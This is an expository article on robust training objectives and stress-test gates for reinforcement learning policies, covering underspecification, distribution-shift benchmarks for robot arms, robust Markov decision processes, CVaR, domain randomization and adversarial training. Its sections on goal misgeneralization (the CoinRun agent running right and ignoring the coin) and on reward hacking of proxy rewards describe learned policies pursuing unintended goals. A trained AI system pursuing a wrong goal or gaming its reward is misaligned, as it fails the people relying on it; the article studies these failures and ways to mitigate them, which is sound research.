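# Robust Training Objectives and Stress-Test Gates for Learned Policies

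## How a policy with good average scores can still be fragile

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In current machine learning, the rule is usually a neural network, often trained by reinforcement learning. The network acts, typically in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Learned policies control robot arms, play games and write chatbots' answers. Such a policy can score very well on average and still fail badly in conditions that its training barely covered. To address this, developers can change what training optimizes, or test the finished policy under hard conditions and not release it if it fails.

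An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a single delivery flight. The return is the total reward that the policy collects in that episode. Returns differ from one episode to the next, because starting positions, weather and sensor noise differ, so ordinary training aims at the average. Write π for the policy and r with a subscript for the reward at each step up to the last step, T. The expected return is then

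J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where E stands for the average over the episodes that the policy would meet in the nominal environment, meaning the conditions that developers assume in ordinary training, before any shift or disturbance. Making J(π) as large as possible is the baseline objective. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follow the common practice of shrinking later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. That changes the weight of each step and leaves the averaging over episodes as it was.

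### A drone in three kinds of weather

Suppose that a delivery drone flies in calm weather 90% of the time, in gusts 9% of the time and in storms 1% of the time. Developers have three candidate policies, with these returns per flight:

| Weather | Share of flights | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Gusty | 9% | 80 | 85 | 70 |
| Storm | 1% | −300 | 0 | 60 |
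| **Average return** | | **94.2** | **93.15** | **69.9** |

Policy A's average is 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 80 + 0.01 × (−300), or 90 + 7.2 − 3 = 94.2. Its score of −300 in storms lowers the average by only 3 points because storms are rare. A's average is still 1.05 points higher than B's, so the baseline objective favours A.

An error of less than half a percentage point in the assumed weather frequencies can reverse the ranking of A and B. If storms make up 1.4% of flights and calm weather 89.6%, A's average falls to 92.6 and B's to 92.77. A developer could also miss the storms entirely, because a batch of 100 simulated flights contains none about 37% of the time. In a typical batch without storms, A would average about 98.2 and B about 94.1, so the developer would see a clear lead for A and no evidence of its poor performance in storms.

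A is still the best choice for an operator who flies thousands of deliveries, knows exactly how often storms occur, and is sure that −300 reflects the full harm of a bad storm flight. The reasons to choose otherwise are doubt about those numbers or the view that slightly better deliveries on calm days don't justify some losses.

One remedy is a robust objective, a training goal that accounts for uncertainty, bad tails or worst cases as well as the nominal average. Using one steers training itself away from policies like A. Which policy is chosen depends on the objective. Developers who judged each policy only by its return in its worst weather would choose C, whose average return is 24.3 points lower than A's, while milder rules might lead them to choose B.

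The other remedy leaves the training goal unchanged and adds an acceptance gate, a rule fixed in advance that allows a policy to be released only if its test results meet a threshold. Developers train A as before, then run it on a stress-test suite, a set of deliberately hard or unusual conditions that here would include storms. They see the −300 and withhold the policy. A gate can stop the release of a bad policy, but it doesn't produce a better one, and it can only catch failures in conditions that somebody thought to test or that a search found.

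### Equal scores, different policies

In the drone example, the three policies have different averages, and a table of returns by weather shows their weaknesses. Developers usually have no such table, and their candidates may have nearly identical ordinary scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the training conditions. A procedure that uses only that score cannot distinguish the models that will also do well under other conditions, so incidental choices determine which model it returns.

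D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so a β of 0.3 per day with ten-day infections fits them as well as a β of 0.4 with five-day infections. Later in the epidemic the two parameters matter separately, and the paper shows pairs that match on the early data but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

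Large neural networks behave similarly. The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The team found no reliable correlation between a copy's scores on the ordinary and pixelated images. The difference between training images and pixelated ones could explain the general drop in accuracy, but it should have affected all 50 copies about equally, so it doesn't explain the spread among them.

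In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of clean recorded speech, changing only the random seed. On held-out speech of the same kind, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that scored best on the held-out speech scored worst. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on the error gaps between demographic groups.

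Unlike these image classifiers and speech recognizers, policies can also diverge because each action affects which situations come next. Hussing and colleagues note that training runs with similar final returns can produce policies that differ in behavior, robustness and ways of failing. They also point out that this complicates safety checks, because an improvement seen after a developer changes something and retrains may come from the luck of the new run.

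### Robot arms under shifted conditions

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates shifts in the starting state, the dynamics (how the world responds to actions), the reward and the observations. In its small grid world, the agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom, stationary obstacles begin to move, the rewards take new values, or the agent's view is offset by one cell. To measure how much a shift hurts performance, researchers commonly train without it and introduce it only afterwards. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust training methods, does this by default, with the policy frozen during the test.

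The broadest recent evidence comes from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which builds on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many policies now come close to a perfect score on the original tasks. The new benchmark keeps each task's goal and success test but changes the conditions in 42 ways. Of these, 22 are static shifts, which testers set before the episode begins, such as moving the target, tilting a camera, swapping two objects or adding a constant delay to the controls. The other 20 are runtime interventions, which occur while the arm is working. For example, the target moves as the gripper approaches, the camera image freezes, or the robot repeats its last command.

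The benchmark's creators ran 17 published policies on eight tasks. Ordinary success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Averaged over the static shifts they ranged from 33.9% to 71.2%, a mean loss of about 32 percentage points, and over the runtime interventions from 35.3% to 81.8%, a mean loss of 26.5 points. Every policy lost ground on both. Six of them show how little the ordinary score reveals:

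| Policy | Ordinary success (%) | Under static shifts (%) | Under runtime interventions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |

The first five policies score within 1.4 points of each other on the ordinary tasks, but their scores span more than 15 points under either kind of change. FastWAM beats π0.5 by 4.5 points in ordinary conditions but loses to it under both kinds of change. Much of FastWAM's loss under static changes comes from changes to the camera input. It succeeded 5.2% of the time under shifts to camera position, image formation and image quality, against 70.8% for Cosmos Policy, whose ordinary score is almost the same. One static change, to the timing of control, cut 15 of the 17 policies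 to 5% success or less, while X-VLA kept 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%.

The static and runtime results also don't predict each other. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the testers moved an object's target location before the start, and 29.2% when they moved it partway through. With camera changes, it did worse in the static test, succeeding 6.3% of the time with a fixed offset and 60.8% when the camera moved during the episode.

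Combining changes lowered success rates further. Five tested policies had success rates between 69.6% and 87.5% when the fit between an object and its container was altered, and between 86.7% and 99.2% when objects were recoloured. With both changes at once, all five fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%. This result needs some caution because the scores all lie near one in eight and there are eight tasks, so the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy.

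The policies tested on *LIBERO-Pro2.0* differ in architecture and training data, so the spread in their scores is not underspecification in the strict sense, where the same procedure yields different models. The benchmark's averages are also not weighted by how often each kind of change occurs in a real kitchen or warehouse, so a 26-point loss does not predict how often a robot would fail in use.

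### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

Some of the failures in these robot tests do not look like simple confusion, because the policies' movements remained orderly even though they served no purpose. When the testers moved the target away from its usual place, policies still reached for where it had commonly been in training. When they removed the target, policies carried out the original grasp anyway. The benchmark's creators caution that these observations do not by themselves prove memorization.

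*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a much cleaner example using CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the right end had required the same behaviour in every training level, so the agent received the same rewards whichever goal it pursued.

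A policy that competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting shows goal misgeneralization, as distinct from a capability failure, in which it stops doing anything useful. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe each one. It finished well below the score of about 0 or 1 that it would have earned by standing still or moving at random, which is the main reason to treat goal misgeneralization as the more dangerous failure.

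"Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition requires no inner representation of a goal. People can still disagree about which goal fits the behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level rather than moving right, though further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right". The evidence from the network's running estimate of future reward is a little less clear. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier account of the same work, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) tracked this estimate through one run. It rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than when the coin came into view, but it may have responded to the coin as well.

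A success rate alone can hide this fragility. A later study, also titled *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, the first figure might be mistaken for the score of an agent that tries to reach the coin but often fails. An agent running to the right will often hit a coin by accident, and the study suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

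The baseline objective allows such policies for the same reason that it favours drone policy A. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training situations in which the right and wrong goals require different behaviour. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere, and performs optimally wherever the two goals agree, falls at most α short of the best possible average return. If training accepts any policy within ε of that best average, and α is no larger than ε, it accepts this one. The theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but whether it does depends on which behaviours are easier for the network to learn.

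In the original CoinRun training, no levels had a randomly placed coin (α = 0). When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. However, they already knew to vary the coin's position.

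## How worst cases and uncertainty are written into the training objective

The baseline objective J(π) assumes the nominal environment. Most objectives for robust training instead use the policy's lowest return across an uncertainty set, a collection of environments that the policy might encounter. The trained policy therefore depends heavily on which environments the designer includes in that set.

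### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the system is in a state s and the policy takes an action a. The system then moves to the next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), and the policy receives a reward r. Developers could compute the best policy if they knew P, but in practice they estimate it from a limited record of past transitions. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy may be very sensitive to errors in this estimate.

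They and, independently, Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaced the single estimate with a set 𝒫 of plausible transition probabilities. The objective becomes

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

where R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π when P governs the transitions. It works like a game. The designer commits to a policy, and an imagined opponent, by convention "nature", then picks the worst P that the set allows. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973.

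Developers can use statistics to build the set 𝒫 as a confidence region that contains the true P with probability 95%. Grand-Clément notes that the robust policy's true expected return is then at least as high as its computed worst case, again with probability at least 95%. This guarantee covers errors from having too little data, but not changes in the world after the data are collected.

To find the best policy, an algorithm works backwards from the values of later states. Write V(s) for the best return obtainable from state s onwards, and γ for the discount factor. The ordinary update, called a Bellman backup, is

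V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

with the sum running over the possible next states. The robust backup adds a minimum inside the maximum:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r + γV(s′)] ]

where 𝒫(s, a) holds the transition probabilities that nature may choose after action a in state s.

Suppose a state has two actions, with no immediate rewards or discounting. The risky action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The safe action leads to a state worth 80. The ordinary backup values the risky action at 90, so it picks that one. If the uncertainty set allows any failure chance up to u, the robust backup uses the worst case, u itself, and values the risky action at 100 × (1 − u). With u = 0.15 the risky action is worth 85 and is still chosen, but with u = 0.25 it is worth 75 and the backup picks the safe action.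 The choice changes once u exceeds 0.2. The backup then passes 80 instead of 90 to earlier states, so pessimism at one state can change decisions made well before it.

The amount of data alone can determine which action is chosen. With ten failures in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 5% to 18%, and the risky action still has the higher worst-case value, about 82. Two failures in 20 trials give the same 10% estimate, but the interval widens to about 1% to 32%, and the safe action then has the higher worst-case value.

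An algorithm repeats the backup over all states until the values converge. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, as in the ordinary problem, so with γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to cut the error to a hundredth. Iyengar also identified families of sets, built from confidence regions, for which the robust problem takes only modestly more computation than the ordinary one.

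### Rectangularity and what happens without it

The robust backup takes its minimum separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the choice of model for one state and action never restricts the choices for another. An uncertainty set with this property is called rectangular. It contains every combination of the allowed local choices, just as a rectangle contains every combination of its x and y values.

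Real uncertainty often lacks this property. Suppose a drone flies east to make a delivery and then returns home in the same steady wind, which may blow from the west or the east. A rectangular set also includes a headwind on both legs. Training then prepares the policy for a flight that cannot occur, and probably makes it more cautious than necessary. Iyengar acknowledged that such an opponent "is not always appropriate".

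An example from Grand-Clément can be used to calculate how memory and rectangularity affect the worst-case return. A system returns to its starting state every second step. From there, one of two actions leads to a good state, worth 1, and the other to a bad state, worth 0. Which action leads to which state is fixed but initially unknown. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a policy without memory does best by choosing between the actions with equal probability every time, for a worst-case return of 2.37. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe the resulting state, and pick the good action from then on, which raises the worst-case return to 4.29. If the uncertainty set is made rectangular over states and actions, both actions can lead to the bad state, so the worst-case return is 0 for every policy.

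A weaker version, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose independently in each state but allows its choices for different actions in the same state to be linked. Backups still work, but each one becomes a small game between the policy and nature, and the best policy may have to randomize between actions. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces that game to a small number of simpler geometric problems for a broad class of ambiguity sets.

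Without any rectangularity, nature's choice in one state can constrain its choice in another, so no algorithm can work out the worst case state by state. Grand-Clément gives a proof that merely computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The proof takes the problem of deciding whether some route through a network visits every node exactly once and returns to its start, and restates it as a question about nature's choice. The only reward is at the starting node, so the worst case keeps the system away from that node for as long as possible. The set also requires the probabilities flowing into each node to add up to 1, which ties the states together. Under that condition, nature's best choice is to send the system through all the other nodes first, if the network allows it, so finding that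 choice reveals whether such a route exists. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes finding the best policy as strongly NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones.

Developers usually have to choose between a set that describes the uncertainty accurately and one that an algorithm can handle. Neural-network policies make the problem harder because a robot with cameras and continuous joint angles has far too many states to go through one by one. For these policies, developers mostly approximate the max-min objective by sampling or replace it with a milder one.

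### Averaging over the worst outcomes

A worst-case objective does not account for how likely the worst case is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α does, by averaging the return over the worst fraction α of episodes and leaving out the rest.

In the drone example from the previous section, the worst 10% of flights are the 1% in storms and the 9% in gusts, so storms account for a tenth of that group. Policy A, which returns −300 in storms and 80 in gusts, has a CVaR of 0.1 × (−300) + 0.9 × 80 = 42. The same calculation gives 76.5 for B and 69 for C.

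| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 94.2 | 93.15 | 69.9 | A |
| Worst case over storm shares of 0.5% to 1.5% | 92.2 | 92.7 | 69.85 | B |
| CVaR at 10% | 42 | 76.5 | 69 | B |
| Worst case over calm and gusty weather | 80 | 85 | 70 | B |
| Worst case over all weather | −300 | 0 | 60 | C |

In the second row, the frequency of storms is uncertain, while gusts are fixed at 9% of flights. The last two rows judge each policy by its worst result across a set of weather conditions, and they differ only in whether that set includes storms. Adding storms changes the choice from B to C, even if storms occur in only one in a million flights.

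CVaR requires the designer to choose a level instead of an uncertainty set. At 100% it is the ordinary average, and at 1% in this example it is the return in storms, the worst case. Of the three policies, C has the highest CVaR below 5%, B between 5% and 79%, and A above that. B is therefore the best choice over a wide range of levels, which is some reassurance for a designer who has no strong reason to pick 10%.

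The two approaches are closely related. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues, 2024) uses a theorem that every coherent risk measure, including CVaR, equals the lowest expected value over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 10%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as it really is. For policy A, the worst distribution in this set raises the probability of storms from 1% to 10% and of gusts from 9% to 90%, which again gives an average of 42.

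Clavier and colleagues use a different member of the class, the expectile, because it needs only a small change to common training algorithms. Many of these algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict future returns by minimizing squared errors, which makes it predict the mean. The expectile method gives weight α to errors where the outcome beat the prediction and 1 − α to errors where it fell short. With α = 0.5 the critic still learns the mean, and a lower α makes its predictions pessimistic. In the earlier two-action example, the risky action's value falls from 90 at α = 0.5 to about 69 at α = 0.2, and the other action becomes the better choice once α drops below about 0.31. The method needs data only from the nominal environment, so it can only reweight outcomes that occur there.

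### Domain randomization

Domain randomization is training across randomly varied simulated environments. In Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, the task is to suppress vibration in a car's drivetrain, whose gears have some play between their teeth. The designer lists the uncertain physical quantities, such as inertia, damping and the amount of play, and gives them a probability distribution. At the start of each training episode the simulator draws one set of values, ξ, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The policy acts, the algorithm updates it in the ordinary way, and the next episode brings a new draw. Over many episodes this pursues

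max over π of E[return of π in environment ξ], with ξ drawn from the designer's distribution

This objective is an average with no minimum in it, so it makes a policy robust only to the extent that the sampling distribution gives weight to hard conditions. If the simulator draws the drone's weather at its real frequencies, domain randomization is the same as the baseline objective, and A wins. If it instead draws 80% calm weather, 15% gusts and 5% storms, B wins with an average of 88.75, against 77 for A and 69.5 for C. If all three kinds of weather are equally likely, C wins with 66.7, against 60 for B and −40 for A. The designer can thus obtain any of the three policies by changing the sampling frequencies, perhaps without noticing that this is a choice about risk.

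Training on the average also lets a policy do poorly in part of the range if it gains enough elsewhere. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, saw this in a simulated running robot that did well at low friction at the expense of performance in the rest of the range. They point to EPOpt, an earlier method that draws environments in the same way but trains only on the fraction where the policy performs worst, so the objective is a CVaR over environments.

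Widening the ranges is only a partial solution because it can destabilize training and make policies overcautious. To address this, Yonezawa and colleagues keep a conventional controller designed for the nominal drivetrain and train the network only to correct the controller's output. The network then has less to learn from each unfamiliar drivetrain.

### Training against an opponent that applies forces

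Random draws may seldom produce the conditions that hurt a particular policy most. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues proposed training a second policy to find those conditions. Their method, usually called RARL, treats errors in a simulator as extra forces on the simulated system. If a robot's leg is heavier than the simulator assumes, it behaves somewhat as though something were pushing it down. The second policy's pushes on the robot during training can therefore stand in for modelling errors that nobody has listed.

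The main policy π, the protagonist, chooses actions. The adversary η observes the situation and chooses disturbances, whose size the designer limits. The objective is

max over π of [ min over η of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] ]

where each reward depends on what both of them do. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes the training loop. The algorithm holds the adversary fixed and updates the protagonist, then holds the protagonist fixed and updates the adversary, and keeps alternating. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's with the sign reversed.

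The limit on the disturbances serves as the uncertainty set. In the variant Vinitsky and colleagues tested, the adversary's output is added to the protagonist's action. They limit the protagonist's action to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's output to between −0.25 and 0.25. They apply the limits separately because, with a single limit on the sum, the protagonist could cancel the adversary by always acting at full strength.

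A trained adversary finds a bad disturbance but not necessarily the worst one, so a high return during training may only mean that the adversary is weak. The adversary may also be predictable. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If a single deterministic adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or turns. Their remedy is to train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode, so that a policy that adapts to only one of them is vulnerable to another. They tested the trained policies against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did far worse than in training, while those trained against three held up.

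According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), an adversary may also learn faster than the protagonist, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The paper scores the contest by dividing the protagonist's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances, so larger disturbances raise the denominator as well as the numerator.

### Perturbed observations

Forces change what happens to the system, whereas a faulty or manipulated sensor changes only what the policy knows about it. In training against perturbed observations, the simulator holds the true state s. An adversary ν replaces it with a false reading ν(s), which must lie within a distance ε of the truth. The policy chooses its action from the false reading, and the simulator then works out the next state and the reward from the true state and that action. The objective is

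max over π of [ min over ν of E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, π(ν(sₜ)))] ], with ν(s) always within ε of s

Suppose a drone cuts its motors when its altimeter reads below 0.2 metres, and the adversary can change that reading by up to ε = 0.5 metres. Whenever the drone is less than 0.7 metres up, the adversary can push the reading below 0.2 metres and make the drone fall. Training pushes the policy towards a rule that lands safely despite false readings, such as descending slowly until a contact switch confirms the landing. Random sensor noise of the same size would cause the fall occasionally, but the adversary causes it on every flight.

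Adversaries of this kind may alter either the camera images alone or all the state readings, according to the survey of earlier work in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A distance limit ε suits numerical readings better than images. Fog or a tilted camera changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, so a small ε excludes such changes. An ε large enough to include them would also allow images that no camera could produce.

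### Penalties on disagreement among learned models

Often nobody can write down an uncertainty set, because developers don't know where their model is wrong. Disagreement penalties use the training data to locate the doubtful places. Developers train several networks on the same task with different random starting points or different subsets of the data. The networks may predict the next state, the reward or the long-run value of an action. Where data are plentiful their predictions tend to agree, and where data are thin they tend to spread. The policy then maximizes

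average prediction − λ × spread of the predictions

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If five value networks rate a risky action at 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, their mean is 90 and their standard deviation about 7.1. Against a safe action that all five rate at 80, the risky one wins with λ = 1, at 82.9, and loses with λ = 2, at 75.9. A risk-averse extension of RARL, which *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* describes, measures risk in a similar way, as the variance across an ensemble of value networks.

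The penalty does not bound the worst case without further assumptions, since the true value may lie well outside the spread of the networks' predictions. Networks with the same design and training data can also share an error, in which case they agree and the penalty vanishes. For example, if none of a drone's models were trained on storm data, they may all predict a smooth flight through a storm.

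### When the reward is uncertain

All the methods so far assume the reward is correct, or at least do not check whether it measures what the designer wants. Often the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. For example, a traffic controller may earn reward for vehicle speed when the real aim is short commutes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy but does worse on the real aim than an ordinary policy would.

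Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat training as a max-min problem in which the policy maximizes its return under the worst reward function in an uncertainty set. They start from a reference policy whose behaviour is acceptable, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r over the situations this policy visits. The uncertainty set contains every reward function that has that correlation with the proxy, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

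The minimum has an exact formula, and it helps to see where it comes from. Any reward in the set splits into two parts: r times the proxy, and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. Nature controls only the remainder. Its best move is to give low reward to whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy did, in so far as the proxy doesn't account for the change. The worst-case return is then

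r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's.

For a policy with m = 1 and χ² = 5, the last square root is 2. With r = 0.9, the worst case is 0.9 − 0.436 × 2, or about 0.03, which is just better than the reference policy's 0. With r = 0.6, it is 0.6 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, so a policy that appears to improve on the reference could be substantially worse. An earlier method, ORPO, also penalizes departures from the reference policy, but its penalty is based on the whole of χ². The formula of Liu and colleagues subtracts m², so it does not penalize changes that the proxy itself explains.

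A positive worst case guarantees a true improvement over the reference policy, provided that the true reward lies in the set and the new policy does only things the reference policy also did. The correlation places no limit on the reward for actions outside the reference policy's experience, so their worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. In practice, a separate network has to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues found that in ORPO this network was trained too little, which left the penalty too weak to keep policies out of unfamiliar situations.

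The set may also be too broad, since it includes rewards that no sensible person would want. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration, and takes the worst case over the weights alone. This rules out absurd rewards, and the worst-case weights show the designer which features the policy neglects. The method gives no protection if the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list.

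### What the designer has to specify

Each method leaves a different choice to the designer's judgement. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) observes that earlier adversarial methods assume someone has already tuned the uncertainty set so that guarding against everything in it also gives the best performance in deployment. The designer's choices are as follows.

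| Method | What the designer must specify |
|---|---|
| Robust Markov decision process | The allowed transition probabilities for each state and action, usually an estimate and a permitted distance from it |
| CVaR | The fraction of worst outcomes to average, and the distribution of episodes |
| Domain randomization | Which quantities vary, their ranges and how often each value occurs |
| RARL | Where the adversary can apply forces, how strong they can be and how fast it learns |
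| Perturbed observations | Which readings the adversary can alter, and by how much |
| Disagreement penalty | What the models predict, how they come to differ and the penalty's weight λ |
| Reward uncertainty | The proxy, the reference policy and the assumed correlation r |

Some of these numbers can be set from outside information. Developers can use past data to set the size of a confidence region, a sensor's data sheet may list its largest error, and a manufacturer can measure how much the play in its gears varies. Other numbers, such as r, have no outside source. Measuring r directly would require the true reward, and developers use the method because they don't have it. Liu and colleagues say that there is not yet a principled way to choose r. They trained policies at several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which gave an r of 0.3 for their traffic task and 0.9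 for their blood glucose control task.

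## What robust training gains and what it costs

Researchers have usually tested each robust method on its own tasks and disturbances, which makes results hard to compare. *RobustRLlib* tests 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms on the same 273 perturbation configurations, each a specific change to one task. On average, robust training helps, but its advantage shrinks as conditions get harder.

Standard training can produce policies that perform much worse under noise. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated running robot with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Its average return was 5,751 in ordinary conditions. Random noise in its sensor readings, with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut that to 901, and noise of 0.15 cut it to 616. The same amounts of noise in its actions reduced the return less, to 3,790 and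 3,072. Policies degraded more slowly when the noise was also present during training.

### Gains across 220 perturbations

The main comparison in *RobustRLlib* covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 of the configurations, across walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Each algorithm produced five policies from different random seeds, and each frozen policy ran 20 episodes per condition. On the common scale, 0 is a low reference return, such as a random policy's, and 100 is a high one, such as an expert's. The benchmark sorts the changes into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level alters gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the strongest by 40%.

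At the mildest level, the robust algorithms averaged 10.3 points more than the standard ones. At the strongest level, both groups scored lower, and the robust algorithms' lead fell to 5.1 points.

Some of this lead comes from the standard algorithms on which the robust methods build. A robust method based on a good learner will beat the average standard algorithm even if its robust component adds nothing. The benchmark's creators therefore also compared methods with their own base algorithms, where a matching one existed:

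| Kind of robust method | Gain over the average standard algorithm | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, varied training environments | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, altered training data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, learned models of the environment | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

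Online methods interact with a simulator during training, while offline methods learn from a fixed dataset. The second column is the better estimate of what robustness training adds, and it is clearly positive for both online groups. The gain is less certain for offline methods, because two of their three rows each cover only one method. A fixed dataset may also contain too few of the situations that a shift would produce. The online figures may somewhat overstate the gain, because two of the three methods behind the 5.5-point figure trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base algorithm.

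In a separate test of 44 perturbations on a one-legged hopping robot, the shift a method was designed for was only a rough guide to which method would perform best. DR-SAC, which combines domain randomization with a standard algorithm called SAC, targets changes in dynamics. It led the online methods under those changes and also under delayed execution. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that falsifies observations, led under both observation errors and corrupted actions. RARL also targets dynamics but did not lead in that category. Among offline methods, the leader varied with the source of the shift. The rankings also depend on the task and on how the testers produce each shift, so a developer would have to compare candidates on the intended task.

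### Too much caution

An uncertainty set that is too wide can make a policy needlessly cautious. In the drone example, adding even very rare storms changed the choice from policy B to policy C.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives an extreme example in a small grid world. The agent earns a reward at a goal in one corner and loses 1 point if it enters a pit. Moves always work as intended, so an ordinary planning algorithm finds a route to the goal. With the robust backup and a rather large uncertainty set, the agent avoids the path to the goal.

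In a simplified case, an agent must make five moves past pits to reach a goal worth 1. Falling into a pit is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0. The uncertainty set allows a chance u of slipping into a pit on every move, so the worst-case chance of arriving is (1 − u)⁵. With u = 0.10, that chance is 59%, the worst-case value of the trip is 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18, and the agent goes. With u = 0.15, the chance is 44%, the value is about −0.11, and the agent stays away. If the true chance of slipping is zero, staying away gives up a guaranteed reward of 1.

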